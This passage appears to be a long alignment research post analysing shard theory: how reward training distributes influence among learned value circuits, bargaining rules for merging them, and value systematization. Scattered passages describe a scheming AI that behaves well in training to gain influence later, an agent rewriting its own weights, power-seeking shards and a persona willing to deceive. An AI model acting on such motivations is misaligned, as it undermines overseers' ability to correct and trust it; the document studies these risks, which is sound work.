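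Rewarding the agent for a fake, by contrast, strengthens the lookalike shard while the intended shard is inactive. The weights determine how easily the lookalike shard wins a later conflict. It bids for real diamonds too, since they look like diamonds. Suppose the bids add up, and the intended shard has a weight of 990 and the lookalike shard 1,000. A real diamond then scores 1,990 and a fake scores 1,000, so the agent prefers the real one unless it can get at least two fakes for the same effort. If the weights are instead 1 and 1,024, a real diamond scores 1,025 and a fake 1,024, and the agent will switch to fakes if they take even slightly less effort.

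The linear rule therefore protects real diamonds only while fakes are fairly expensive. Glass is much cheaper than diamond, so an agent that can manufacture either might fill its warehouses with glass in both cases. Turner was right that an agent with both shards would value both things, but that doesn't determine which it would make.

When trainers recognise a fake, they can penalise the agent for approaching it. Each penalty weakens the lookalike shard, and if trainers catch thirty fakes for every ten they miss, the shard loses more influence than it gains. Wentworth replied that this works only for fakes a human can spot. If the network can tell convincing fakes from poor ones, the penalties will push it towards the convincing ones.

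Turner also counted on rewards for collecting diamonds in video games or text adventures to strengthen only the diamond shard, but they may not. A diamond in a text adventure neither looks like a diamond nor is one, so rewards for collecting it would strengthen whatever the real and fictional cases have in common. That might be the idea of a diamond, or just success at a task involving the word.

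### Growth through several layers

In a real network, a shard's influence usually passes through several layers of weights. The simplest version replaces the shard's single strength w with a product of two weights, u · v. The push on u is then proportional to v, and the push on v is proportional to u. If the two are equal, w grows at the rate

dw/dt = 2 · G · w

where G is the push that the rewards give to the shard's overall strength. Growth is now proportional to size, so a shard that starts small stays small for a long time.

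Suppose the diamond shard starts at 0.01 and the lookalike shard at 0.001, and both receive the same push. When the diamond shard reaches 1, the lookalike shard has reached only 0.1. In the additive case, they would have gained equal amounts and finished almost level. With three layers, each shard grows in proportion to w to the power 4/3. When the diamond shard reaches 1, the lookalike shard is still below 0.004, so the ratio between them has grown from 10 to 1 to about 257 to 1.

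This growth is exponential, but it doesn't fully support Wentworth's argument. Suppose both shards start at 0.001 in the two-layer case, and the lookalike shard gets a 1 per cent stronger push because of the ten errors. When the diamond shard reaches 1, the lookalike shard is at about 1.07. A tenfold head start matters far more than a 1 per cent advantage in reward, because the push fades once the agent has learned the task. The rewards for fakes could still have an effect after that, so very long training might change the outcome.

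Influence can therefore become concentrated in one shard simply because it began with stronger connections. Pretraining might give that advantage to the diamond shard, as Turner supposed, or to a shard for shiny things.

### Competition between features in trained networks

Researchers have studied this kind of competition in small networks and image classifiers, mostly between 2018 and 2023. These networks don't pursue goals, and their "features" are properties of the input that help predict a label, but the same algebra describes how they learn.

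*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation". It analyses a network with two useful features, one present in every example and the other in only some. The common feature takes over most of the learning signal, and the network learns the rarer one slowly. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) developed the theory for networks trained with the cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of error for classifiers. With this loss, the push from an example shrinks as the network gives the correct answer a higher probability, just as the factor 1 − p shrinks in the policy gradient. If one feature already gives a correct answer with a score of 5, a second feature receives about a 75th of the push it would have received at a score of zero.

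Their test on coloured digits resembles Wentworth's scenario. A network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network that identified every shape correctly would score only 75 per cent. The researchers coloured the training digits so that colour matched the label 80 or 90 per cent of the time, which made colour a better predictor than shape. In the test, colour matched the label only 10 per cent of the time. An ordinary network scored 91.1 per cent in training and 23.7 per cent in the test.

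They then trained a network with a different penalty, spectral decoupling, which discourages large outputs instead of large weights. This stops a strong feature from preventing the network from learning weaker ones. The network scored 70.0 per cent in training and 68.4 per cent in the test. It had still learned to use colour, since it scored 9.4 per cent on blank images with only the misleading colour, the same as the ordinary network. But it was less confident about colour and had also learned shape, which usually outweighed colour when a digit was present.

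The penalty therefore determined whether the proxy replaced the intended feature or formed in addition to it, as Turner suggested to Soares. The result favours Wentworth for ordinary training, where the better-fitting proxy dominated, but it also means that concentration isn't inevitable. Pezeshki and colleagues found a similar improvement when a network had to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85 per cent of the training images, and accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 40 to 83 per cent. However, they tuned the digit experiment with access to the test conditions, which trainers won't have if they don't know which proxy to worry about.

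Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found that influence was even more concentrated. They built datasets in which each coordinate alone could predict the label. One coordinate separated the two classes with a single cut-off, while along the others the classes alternated in bands, so a classifier needed several. To see which coordinates a trained network used, they shuffled the values of some coordinates between examples and measured how much worse the network performed. With one simple coordinate and 249 banded ones, shuffling all 249 made no difference, but shuffling the simple one reduced the network to guessing.

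Image classifiers behaved the same way when trained on pictures of handwritten digits joined to pictures of vehicles, with a zero always paired with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard networks used the digits and disregarded the vehicles, although one of them could reach 95.4 per cent accuracy on the vehicles alone. Once that network could classify the images by their digits, training no longer favoured learning the vehicle features.

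One of their experiments is direct evidence against weighting by bits. They added noise to the simple coordinate so that it predicted only 95 per cent of the labels, while each banded coordinate still predicted all of them. Wentworth's rule would give the banded coordinates overwhelming weight in a large training set. But the networks relied only on the simple coordinate and scored about 95 per cent on new data, even after the researchers tried many training settings.

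The same networks scored between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent on their training data. They had evidently memorised most of the exceptions without learning the rule that explained them, as Pope told Wentworth a neural network would. The experiment does not refute Wentworth's answer that human errors often follow simple patterns, because the rule it tested was complicated.

Shah and colleagues also averaged several independently trained networks, a standard kind of ensemble. The average still depended entirely on the simplest feature, because every network had learned that same feature. Adding networks doesn't spread influence if they all come from the same training with the same biases.

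These datasets are artificial, partly because "feature" has no general definition. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines the term rigorously and establishes the same bias in networks with a single hidden layer. It is less clear how much of this applies to a large pretrained network, for which a diamond may already be as simple a feature as a colour.

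### The advantage of being useful in many tasks

A shard can also gain influence by taking part in many different tasks. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) studied networks with several kinds of input and output, where each task maps one kind of input to one kind of output. The networks could give every task its own pathway or send many tasks through a shared one. Each task on a pathway adds to the gradient on its weights, so shared pathways learn faster. By the time the separate pathways begin to grow, the shared one has often solved the problem.

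When training covered about 40 per cent of the possible connections, the shared pathway reliably dominated, and the network could perform tasks it had never trained on. When training covered only a few connections, the shared pathway had too little advantage over the others, and the network did badly on untrained tasks. The threshold was also around 40 per cent in versions with real images, one of which had 10,000 possible tasks.

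This supports Turner's expectation that the diamond shard will gain the most influence overall and that a power-seeking shard will form, since both are useful in most of the training tasks. A shard that only exploits one trainer's habit of mistaking glass for diamond would be useful much less often. But a shard for things that look like diamonds would be useful in nearly every task where the robot sees one, so it could share the diamond shard's advantage.

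The parallel with Turner's robot is uncertain for two reasons. Saxe and colleagues specified in advance which pathways were active for each task, whereas a real network has to learn which to use. The race also depends on starting with small weights. When the initial weights were large, the networks learned their training tasks just as well but formed no shared pathway, because their random initial features were already rich enough. A robot that begins with a pretrained network doesn't start from small random weights, and its later training might or might not form shared pathways.

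### When competing circuits can coexist

The competition doesn't always end with one winner. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) studied networks that first memorise their training examples and much later, after their training score is perfect, learn a general rule. They explain this as competition between a memorising circuit, which forms quickly, and a general circuit, which forms slowly. Their toy model uses the product of two weights described above, and slows the general circuit by giving it a small starting value.

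The general circuit eventually takes over because of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This circuit can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights, so the network can reduce the penalty by shifting strength to it. In the paper's model, giving a circuit strength w requires weights of total size w^(1/κ) · P, where P is larger for less efficient circuits and κ plays roughly the role of the number of layers. Depending on κ, the best solution provably either gives all the strength to the more efficient circuit or divides it between both.

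Weight decay penalises the square of that size. Suppose P² is 1 for one circuit and 2 for the other, and their strengths must add up to 1. If κ is 1, the total penalty is smallest when the efficient circuit has two thirds of the strength and the other has one third. If κ is 4, the penalty is 1 when the efficient circuit has all the strength, 2 when the other has it all, and about 2.1 when they share it equally, which is worse than either. Even a slight difference in efficiency can then determine which circuit gets all the strength.

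This argument for concentration in deep networks doesn't depend on labelling errors, but it assumes that the circuits are separate. Two shards that both use the network's diamond concept can share most of the parameter norm it requires, so keeping both adds little to the total. Varma and colleagues also simplified the toy model by treating each circuit as a fixed table of answers with an adjustable strength.

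"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" reports that in real networks, one circuit can take over or two can share influence. A circuit that memorises examples becomes less efficient with each new one it has to store, while a circuit that has learned a general rule stays equally efficient however many examples there are. At some critical amount of training data, the two are equally efficient. The general rule took over in networks trained on much more data than that. Near the critical amount, one network settled at 83 per cent accuracy on new examples, which the paper attributes to a mixture of the two circuits.

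The same reasoning may help with the dispute between Pope and Wentworth about reward errors. Each mistake a network memorises takes up some of its capacity. Learning the pattern behind the mistakes takes more capacity than memorising one of them, but the amount doesn't grow with the number of mistakes. With few mistakes, a network might do better to keep the diamond rule and memorise the exceptions, as Pope expected. With thousands that share a simple pattern, learning the pattern would take less capacity. Random slips have no pattern to learn, so they are the least likely to produce a proxy shard.

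### Dominance without the exponential

Wentworth also gave reasons that don't depend on the exponential rule for expecting a proxy to dominate. The first was that training might be long and use varied data. This would expose more cases where the intended shard fails to match the rewards, although variety also favours whatever is useful across many tasks.

Training might also be surprisingly good at finding the best possible fit, in which case every shard with an imperfect fit would die out. The noisy-coordinate experiment is evidence against this, at least for small networks, because the networks in it kept the worse predictor when a perfect one was available.

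He also suggested that the proxy might be a more natural concept than the intended one, and that competition between shards might be winner-take-all, either at the moment of decision or for some other reason. A shard for the proxy would then need only a small selective advantage to win. The experiments support this better, since networks settled on a single feature when several would have worked, usually the simplest. If convincing fakes and real diamonds form one natural category for a network, a shard for that category could crowd out a shard for real diamonds even with few labelling errors.

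Turner relied on the same kind of competition. In his story, the diamond shard already earns the rewards, so it starves any strange new concept that might replace it. He calls this "job security" for the diamond concept. In the comments, he also predicted that this effect would keep the lookalike shard weak. But if it is strong enough to do that, it should also suppress many of the subshards for gems, bright objects and shiny things that he wanted to include in the bargaining. He could answer that those subshards formed earlier, or in situations where the diamond shard wasn't active. Without such an answer, his defence of the diamond shard weakens his case for a large ensemble.

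### Selection by behaviour

In a more recent paper, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, consider which motivations training will favour, without assuming a particular update rule. They start from the principle that a pattern of thought gains influence if it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen that pattern. This is close to shard theory's account of reward, but it also applies to other kinds of selection, such as training an AI on text it wrote itself.

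Several kinds of motivation can pass this test equally well. An AI might pursue whatever gets it selected, such as reward. It might be a schemer, which behaves well during training to gain influence later. Or it might have a kludge, a patchwork of motivations that produces well-rewarded behaviour only when they act together. A diamond shard combined with shards for exceptions would be a kludge.

If a kludge of forty shards and a single desire for reward lead to the same actions throughout training, the rewards don't favour either. The number of decisive shards then depends on priors, which in the behavioral selection model are everything besides the rewards that makes one pattern more likely than another. These would include simplicity, a strong starting position and usefulness across tasks. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that nearly identical behaviour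 in training can have radically different consequences in deployment, depending on the motivation behind it. Trainers therefore couldn't tell which kind of agent they had, even from perfect rewards.

The follow-up also concedes that the model leaves out how an AI's motivations change when it reflects on them, the stage that mattered most to Turner. One reader also objected that if an AI keeps learning after its release, selection never stops, so any prediction has to be about a specific moment.

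In another account of language models, training selects among units much larger than shards. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A reward that makes a character more likely strengthens all of that character's traits, including ones that played no part in earning the reward. This kind of training might also come closer to Wentworth's Bayesian rule than the additive updates do, because each reward would act as evidence about which character is present. An agent could then have thousands of shards that gained influence together, and rewarding it for a convincing fake might strengthen a whole character who is willing to deceive.

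## How many shards could become one stable set of values

Turner's diamond story depends on the values handshake, the step at which the agent's shards settle on one joint set of values, but he wrote only a couple of paragraphs about it. The basic argument is that an agent whose shards obstruct one another wastes things those shards steer towards, so it has a reason to adopt one consistent policy. It is much harder to work out how much influence each shard gets over that policy.

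### The argument, premise by premise

Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The agent's shards sometimes obstruct one another, so that a different policy would give at least one of them more of what it steers towards and none of them less.
2. The agent can foresee this, because it has learned which shards activate in which situations.
3. The agent can bind its future self to a different policy, for instance by rewriting its weights.
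4. The shards that are active when it considers the change bid for it.
5. An agent that has removed every loss of this kind acts as if it had a single utility function, and by the standard of that function it has no reason to change.

Turner's agent that misses 100 remote diamonds because it looks at nearby ones is an example of the first premise. In a later discussion with Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, he described an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. Its dog shard makes it daydream about dogs at work, so its work suffers and it ends up with fewer dogs as well as fewer diamonds.

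Foresight and self-editing are fairly safe assumptions for the AI Turner imagines. It can read and change its own weights, compare itself with saved earlier copies, and test a change on an isolated copy first. Premise 4 is less obvious, since a shard that only reacts to a diamond in view can't evaluate a policy. Turner supposes that the agent's shards share one planner. The planner drafts a plan, the agent's model of the world predicts the consequences, and the shards bid on the prediction. A very simple shard could then bid for a clever plan, as long as something in the prediction activates it.

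Premise 5 is the largest claim. Suppose the agent is in a vault each morning, where its subshard for seeing diamonds is active, and it will give up 20 diamonds for an extra hour of looking at them. Each afternoon it is in a workshop, where that subshard is dormant, and it will give up an hour of looking at diamonds to get 2 more. After one trade of each kind, it has 18 fewer diamonds and has gained no extra time looking at them.

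An agent that valued an hour at the same number of diamonds in both rooms would never make both trades. If that number were between 2 and 20, it would refuse both. A utility function is mostly a set of fixed exchange rates like this one, between everything and everything else. But the argument only gives the agent a reason to fix some rate, not a particular one. The subshard for seeing diamonds does better if an hour is worth 19 diamonds, and the subshard for acquiring them does better if it is worth 3, so they can still bargain over the rate.

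Turner and Dai also disagreed about how far the process would go. In the diamond story, the agent adopts a utility function that applies in every context. Turner told Dai he expected a looser rule of thumb that gets the agent close to the best available trade-offs in situations it expects to meet, because working out a policy for bizarre situations would waste computation. Dai asked why the shards would stop there, since an explicit utility function would guarantee that they never obstructed one another again and would make it easier to merge with other agents. An agent that handles only the common cases is still open to losses in the rare ones, so Dai is probably right that the shards would be pushed toward an explicit utility function, at least if the agent has computation to spare.

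### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about the form that a group's utility function can take. It concerns several parties who all rank the same lotteries, with the same odds. Suppose that

- each party ranks the lotteries by the expected value of some utility function uᵢ;
- the group as a whole also ranks them by the expected value of some utility function U;
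- whenever every party is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent too.

Then there are fixed numbers λ₁, …, λₙ and c for which

U = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ + c

If the group also prefers any lottery that at least one party prefers and none opposes, some set of positive weights works.

In outline, the proof starts from the third condition, which makes the group's utility for a lottery depend only on the parties' expected utilities. Tossing a coin to choose between two lotteries averages each party's expected utilities, and also the group's. The function that takes the parties' utilities to the group's must therefore preserve averages, which means it is a weighted sum plus a constant.

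It is reasonable to assume that shards share the same odds, because all the shards in an agent presumably draw on the same model of the world. It is more doubtful that each shard has a utility function. Pope and Turner estimated in 2022 that most shards optimise about as much as a bacterium or a thermostat, and a thermostat has no preferences between lotteries. The theorem also assumes that the group has a utility function, so it can't replace premise 5.

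In a handshake, two shards with the same utility function u contribute λ₁u + λ₂u, which is a single term with a larger weight. The number of terms in the result therefore depends on how many different goals the shards have, and a thousand circuits that all track diamonds would produce only one term. The theorem doesn't specify the weights, which determine how an hour in the vault trades off against other goals.

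### Dividing a hundred units

Turner's best guess was that, above a cutoff, a shard's share in the result is roughly linear in its strength. Whether that holds depends on the bargaining rule the shards use. Suppose the agent has 100 units of matter and energy to divide between a diamond shard of strength 95 and a games shard of strength 5, and neither shard gets anything unless they agree.

| Rule | Diamond shard | Games shard |
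|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, each shard's utility equal to its units | 100 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, utility equal to the square root of its units | 99.7 | 0.3 |
| Weighted sum, utility equal to the logarithm of its units | 95 | 5 |
| Weighted Nash bargaining, utility equal to its units | 95 | 5 |
| Symmetric Nash bargaining, utility equal to its units | 50 | 50 |

With linear utilities, each unit adds 95 to the weighted sum if it goes to diamonds and 5 if it goes to games, so diamonds get everything. With logarithmic utilities, the first few units a shard gets add much more to its utility than later ones, and the weighted sum is largest when the shares are proportional to the weights.

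Nash bargaining, which John Nash proposed in 1950, starts from what each party would get without a deal. The symmetric version picks the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over that fallback. The weighted version first raises each gain to a power that reflects the party's bargaining strength, here 0.95 and 0.05. Neither version depends on the units used to measure each party's utility. This is an advantage for shards, which have no obvious common scale. Maximising a weighted sum can give a different result if one shard's utilities are all multiplied by ten.

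The fallback, meaning what happens if the shards reach no deal, can matter as much as the bargaining rule. Suppose that without a deal the agent would turn 60 units into diamonds and waste the other 40 in internal conflict. The shards are then bargaining over only the 40. Symmetric bargaining gives the diamond shard 80 units in total and the games shard 20, while weighted bargaining gives them 98 and 2. In Turner's story, the diamond subshards already direct the agent in most situations, so their fallback is good and the other shards have little to offer them.

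It is also unclear why the shards would bargain. Suppose each shard's bid for a plan is its strength times the units it would receive, and the agent chooses the plan with the highest total. "Make only diamonds" scores 9,500 and "split everything 95 to 5" scores 9,050, so the agent rewrites itself to make only diamonds. Turner listed a similar danger among the problems a reflective AI would face, an "internal coup" in which some shards suddenly bid to rebalance the agent in their own favour. To reach a compromise, the weaker shards need either a way to block or penalise a plan, or utilities with diminishing returns.

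Turner's training plan makes diminishing returns less likely for the most important shard. Its lotteries reward the AI for gambling, which pushes the subshard for acquiring diamonds towards linear utility. Suppose this works and only the games shard has diminishing returns. The agent might then maximise d + 5 · ln(g), where d and g are the units it gives to diamonds and games. With 100 units it gives games 5, which looks like a fixed 5% share, but it still gives games only 5 when it has a million.

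Linear shares are also in tension with Harsanyi's theorem. If both shards have linear utilities, both are indifferent between an equal split and a fair coin toss for everything, since each expects 50 units either way. By the theorem's third condition, the agent must be indifferent too. But an agent that maximises 95 · ln(d) + 5 · ln(g) would do almost anything to avoid the toss. Linear shards could still commit to a 95–5 split, or to a lottery with those odds, but no weighted sum of their utilities makes that split the agent's single best outcome. Turner's guess fits best with shards that all have roughly logarithmic utilities, and he gave no reason to expect such utilities.

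Trade improves the weaker shards' prospects somewhat. Turner expected the final utility function to reflect specialisation, with one kind of comet going to a shard for making staples and another to the diamond shard. Suppose the staple shard has strength 5 and the diamond shard 95, and a tonne of a certain comet yields either 30 units of staples or 1 unit of diamonds. Even a weighted sum of linear utilities then gives that comet to the staple shard, because 5 × 30 is more than 95 × 1. With these weights, the staple shard gets only resources that are more than 19 times as good for making staples as for making diamonds.

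### The cutoff and the number of terms

Turner set the cutoff at whether the other shards endorse a shard at all on reflection. He doubted that his own spider-avoiding shard would noticeably affect the values he finally settled on. Elsewhere he wrote that to survive, a shard has to be active broadly and while the agent is reflecting, and that strong influence in one kind of situation isn't enough.

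An agent might have one shard of strength 60, one of strength 30, and ten of strength 1. Without a cutoff, the ten small shards together contribute a tenth of the result. If none of the ten is endorsed, the agent ends up with two terms, weighted two to one. If the same total strength were spread over twenty-five endorsed shards of strength 4, the agent would end up with twenty-five terms. That is why Turner thought an agent whose strength is concentrated in a few shards might end up with fewer terms. Whether extra terms make a good outcome more likely is a separate question.

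The inference is sound if stronger shards are more likely to be endorsed, but they might not be. A strong craving can fail the test while a weak preference for honesty passes. An agent with many shards could therefore lose nearly all of them at the cutoff and end up with as few terms as an agent that started with few.

### Committees with vetoes

Wentworth had already worked on a similar problem in his 2019 essay *Why Subagents?*. He started from financial markets, which are hard to exploit and yet don't seem to maximise any utility function. He attributed this to incomplete preferences. For some pairs of options, a market prefers neither, and which one it ends up with depends on where it started. He argued that any system that has such preferences and can't be exploited behaves like a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over every change.

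Wentworth retracted part of this in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell. He credits Soares with persuading him that such a committee has a reason to turn itself into a single utility maximiser. He and Lorell illustrate this with a choice of pizza.

| Utility for | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

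John and David start with one pizza, and someone occasionally offers to swap it for another. They accept only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom although both like pepperoni better. No utility function describes the pair's preferences, because it would have to rate mushroom equal to anchovy and anchovy equal to pepperoni, and therefore mushroom equal to pepperoni, when both of them prefer pepperoni.

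Before any offers arrive, John and David could agree to give up those vetoes. Whether this helps both of them depends on how often each offer comes. Suppose that over a few years they can expect 30 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 90 to swap anchovy for pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes entirely, John gains 150 units of utility and David loses 30. So when they sign the agreement, John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with a probability of one third. On average, 30 swaps of each kind then go through. They eat as much anchovy as before, 30 pizzas have in effect changed from mushroom to pepperoni, and each of them gains 30 units on average.

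*Why Not Subagents?* generalises this. Whenever a system prefers B to A and has no preference between a third option C and either of them, some randomised contract of this kind makes every subagent better off. Preferences with such a gap are therefore unstable, and those without one fit a utility function. A reader objected that David may well still have his veto after the draw, so the contract often leaves the gap open. The reply was that the contract only has to improve matters, not be the best one possible. As long as a gap remains, the subagents can improve on their arrangement. This leaves a bargaining problem, which the essay doesn't solve.

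Wentworth's later argument therefore supports the part of Turner's account in which many influences become one utility function. It doesn't help with the weights, which Turner cared about most. The essay also assumes that the subagents agree about which offers are likely, and that they ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign an agreement. It suggests that a designer, or training itself, could plan in place of the subagents. For an AI, the "handshake" would then happen during training, without any shard taking part.

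The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who had proposed using incomplete preferences to keep AI systems willing to be shut down, objected that the essay considers only one way of choosing. An agent could accept a swap between two options when it prefers neither, as long as it never takes anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Such an agent could trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, but if it traded pepperoni for anchovy, it would then refuse mushroom. Later formal work supports his objection, showing that an agent that plans in a suitable way can avoid every dominated course of action and still have incomplete preferences.

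Philosophers had already defended agents with incomplete preferences. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, point out that such preferences are everywhere in ordinary life and argue for revising decision theory so that it can guide these agents. If they are right, premise 5 is too strong. A reflective agent has a reason to stop wasting things its shards want, but it could do so without deciding every trade-off between them. For example, the diamond agent could commit to acquiring remote diamonds before looking at near ones and leave many other conflicts unsettled.

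The pizza case's relevance to shards depends on how their bids combine. Turner didn't expect shards to have vetoes. If bids add up, the agent has a preference in every room, but that preference changes from one room to the next. Thornley's rule doesn't prevent the resulting loss, because the agent strictly prefers the hour of looking when it is in the vault and the diamonds when it is in the workshop. The pressure towards a single exchange rate between looking and diamonds is stronger here than in the case Wentworth and Thornley argued about.

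### Loud values and reflection

Soares doubted that a shard's strength before reflection is a good guide to what happens to it afterwards. For example, someone might greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel slightly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is much stronger than the unease, but it may not survive reflection. He also noted that people who could never kill a hundred thousand others one by one can still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might start to care about people out of sight, or might conclude that they shouldn't care so much about those in front of them. The outcome depends on how they resolve it, and Soares thought the same would be true of an AI's shards.

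Turner replied that an agent that decides mainly by whether plans lead to more diamonds won't adopt a utility function that leads to fewer. He thought a shard's loudness was imperfect evidence that a person would endorse it, since people are more likely to endorse what they often do and greatly enjoy. He thought the enjoyment of mockery might still lose because other shards, such as those for kindness and empathy, bid directly against it and are more active in reflection. A diamond shard and a staple shard, by contrast, only compete for materials, so they can trade.

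This is a good answer for a shard that no other shard opposes, provided that shard is active at the right time. But reflection, like any other situation, activates some shards more than others. Suppose the diamond shard has strength 95 and a power-seeking shard has strength 5. When the agent thinks about its own design, the power-seeking shard is fully active, but the diamond shard is only a tenth as active as it is near a diamond. Their effective strengths at the handshake are then 9.5 and 5, so even under a linear rule the diamond shard's share falls from 95 per cent to about 66.

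One reader of the exchange accepted that reflection is a context like any other and concluded that trainers could shape it directly, by rewarding the AI when it reflects and decides in favour of diamonds. He wondered how much training in mazes would activate the diamond shard during reflection. Another reader expected the final values to come from the one or very few shards most closely tied to reflective thinking, such as a shard for doing science or for gaining power. The rest would be like his own urge to eat ice cream whenever he sees it, which he plans around and doesn't regard as a moral value. If he is right, thousands of shards could govern an agent's ordinary decisions while only two or three shape its final values.

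Soares also predicted that even an agent with a diamond shard would probably fill the universe with something other than diamond. Turner asked why the diamond shard wouldn't bid against that plan. The shard would do so if the agent foresaw the result. Turner had told Dai that shards would reject any utility function whose consequences they could recognise as absurd, such as a universe tiled with tiny things that barely resemble dogs or diamonds. Dai replied that shards aren't necessarily very smart and might just choose badly. He also worried that competition could force an AI to settle its values before it was ready. Turner agreed that the subject needed a lot more serious thinking, including a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions.

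### When one value absorbs the others

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, thinks the shards' final values may differ from any that they started with. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes a process in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His clearest human example is utilitarianism, in which a person starts with ordinary moral intuitions, including a strong attachment to honesty, and comes to care mainly about total welfare. The person then values honesty only as a means to welfare, and lies whenever lying would serve it better. Ngo objects that shard theory overlooks this possibility, in which negotiations could leave some shards with almost no power.

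This could happen to the honesty shard however strong it was, because a shard loses its term in the utility function when another value explains what it was for. In the division of 100 units, by contrast, a shard's share depended on its weight. The effect on Turner's agent would depend on what absorbs the diamond shard. Its subshards for seeing, approaching and producing diamonds could all become instances of wanting diamonds to exist, which Turner would welcome. But the agent could also come to value diamonds, game victories and spare computers as resources. Ngo expects that an AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling might systematise them into gaining power over the world.

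Ngo describes the process as a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, meaning the preservation of existing values. An agent with N values might unify all but one of them. The remaining value then makes the whole set disproportionately complex, so the agent may drop it. An intended shard is therefore at risk if it doesn't resemble the others. However, Ngo expects early human-level AIs to be more conservative than people, because neural networks are less limited by capacity and data than brains are, and so have less need to simplify.

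A commenter on the essay couldn't see why an agent would do this voluntarily. If it values X, Y and Z for their own sake, and W is a simple rule that generates all three, it can use W as a shortcut and keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. He thought that people start valuing the shortcut itself because human values drift, and that an ideal agent would never forget which was which.

Ngo answered that the original values are often too vague to check against. Someone whose rules forbid killing may approve of pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley, disapprove of pushing a person in front of it, and believe that using a lever or one's hands makes no moral difference. A broader value settles the case, which those rules leave open. He compared this to biology, where people before Darwin had a confused idea that organisms were well fitted to their surroundings, and the theory of evolution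 both explained that idea and changed it.

The commenter still objected in the case of values that are already clear. If someone wants a particular gear to turn once a minute, learning what the whole machine does gives them no reason to want anything else. Both points seem right, and they apply to different shards. "Acquire diamonds" is fairly clear until the AI discovers that it is a program on a server farm and has to decide what acquiring means. A shard for human approval is vague from the start, so a broader value could absorb it more easily.

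The same commenter suggested a simpler way for a shard to disappear. If other values always outvote it, the agent can delete it without changing any decisions and save the effort of computing its bids. His example was a psychopath who would get a slight thrill from a public murder but always cares more about money and power, and so trains himself out of the urge. Such an agent would remove a shard that is active in many decisions but never decisive. If the agent pruned a weak shard before the handshake, the shard would lose its term, even under a rule that would have given it 5 units in 100. Pruning it would be a mistake by the agent's own standards if the shard would have had a use in the handshake or in some later situation.

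*Value systematization* describes all this as very speculative. When it appeared, Ngo knew of no AI that had systematised its beliefs explicitly, as scientists do, let alone its values. The closest example was grokking, in which a model memorises answers and only later switches to a general rule.

### Bargaining or a single planner

Another doubt is whether the shards themselves would do the negotiating. Udell, in explaining shard theory, described shards as individually dumb and said that interesting human behaviour comes from game-like interaction among them. On his account, large coalitions of shards learn to keep rival shards from activating or even forming. One respondent doubted that anything so sophisticated happens between shards in the brain, or that an AI would preserve its values through coalitions. The respondent thought it more likely that a single consequentialist shard, one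 that chooses actions by their predicted results, would preserve them, or that many shards would merge into one consequentialist.

If only one shard can plan, the shards don't bargain. The planning shard treats the others as facts about the system, much as a person treats a tendency to eat pretzels, and keeps or removes them depending on whether they help. The final utility function contains only the planning shard's goal, however strong the other shards were. If the shards merge instead, the result could preserve every shard's goal, with weights, and would be hard to tell apart from the result of Turner's handshake. The main difference is that the shards would never have agreed on the weights, which would come from whatever process merged them. That process might be further training.

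Other critics have complained about the same gap. One asked how shard theory gets from reflexes of the form "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" to parties that have beliefs and negotiate. Ngo thought that the most interesting question about shards was how rational agents emerge from collections of them, and that the theory's advocates were ignoring it. Turner denied ignoring it but agreed that the gap was substantial. He said he had been trying to write out, in rough code, how shard-based planning would work.

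His idea of a shared planner partly answers this, because the shards don't each need to be intelligent. If all the shards can bid on what the planner predicts, several of them can influence the settlement even though only one part of the agent plans. If the planner instead developed inside one shard, with the others attached later as reflexes, a single consequentialist is the better guess. Turner's curriculum would favour diamonds in that case too, since the AI learns to plan on tasks that all end with a diamond. But it also learns on tasks that all reward gaining power, and a planner that formed around power would have little reason to keep valuing diamonds.

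## Whether more shards make it likelier that intended values survive

Turner wanted many shards at the values handshake because each one is another chance that the AI has some of the values its trainers intended. He connected this to his strong preference for a sure 10 per cent of the future (all the matter and energy an AI could ever reach) over a 20 per cent chance of all of it. That preference and his guess that a shard's share of the future is roughly linear in its strength above a cutoff make the argument precise enough to check with arithmetic.

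### More interests at the table

Suppose an agent has n equally strong shards, each with a 0.2 probability of being an intended shard, and after the handshake each shard directs an equal share of the future. If the shards are independent, the chance that at least one is intended is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which rises quickly with n. But the average share that goes to intended shards is 0.2 for every n, because adding shards reduces the share each one directs without changing its probability of being intended.

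Only the spread around that average changes. If ρ is the correlation between any two shards, the standard deviation of the intended share is

√( 0.16 · ( 1/n + ρ · (n − 1)/n ) )

| Number of shards | Chance that at least one is intended, if independent | Average intended share | Standard deviation, if independent | Standard deviation, if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
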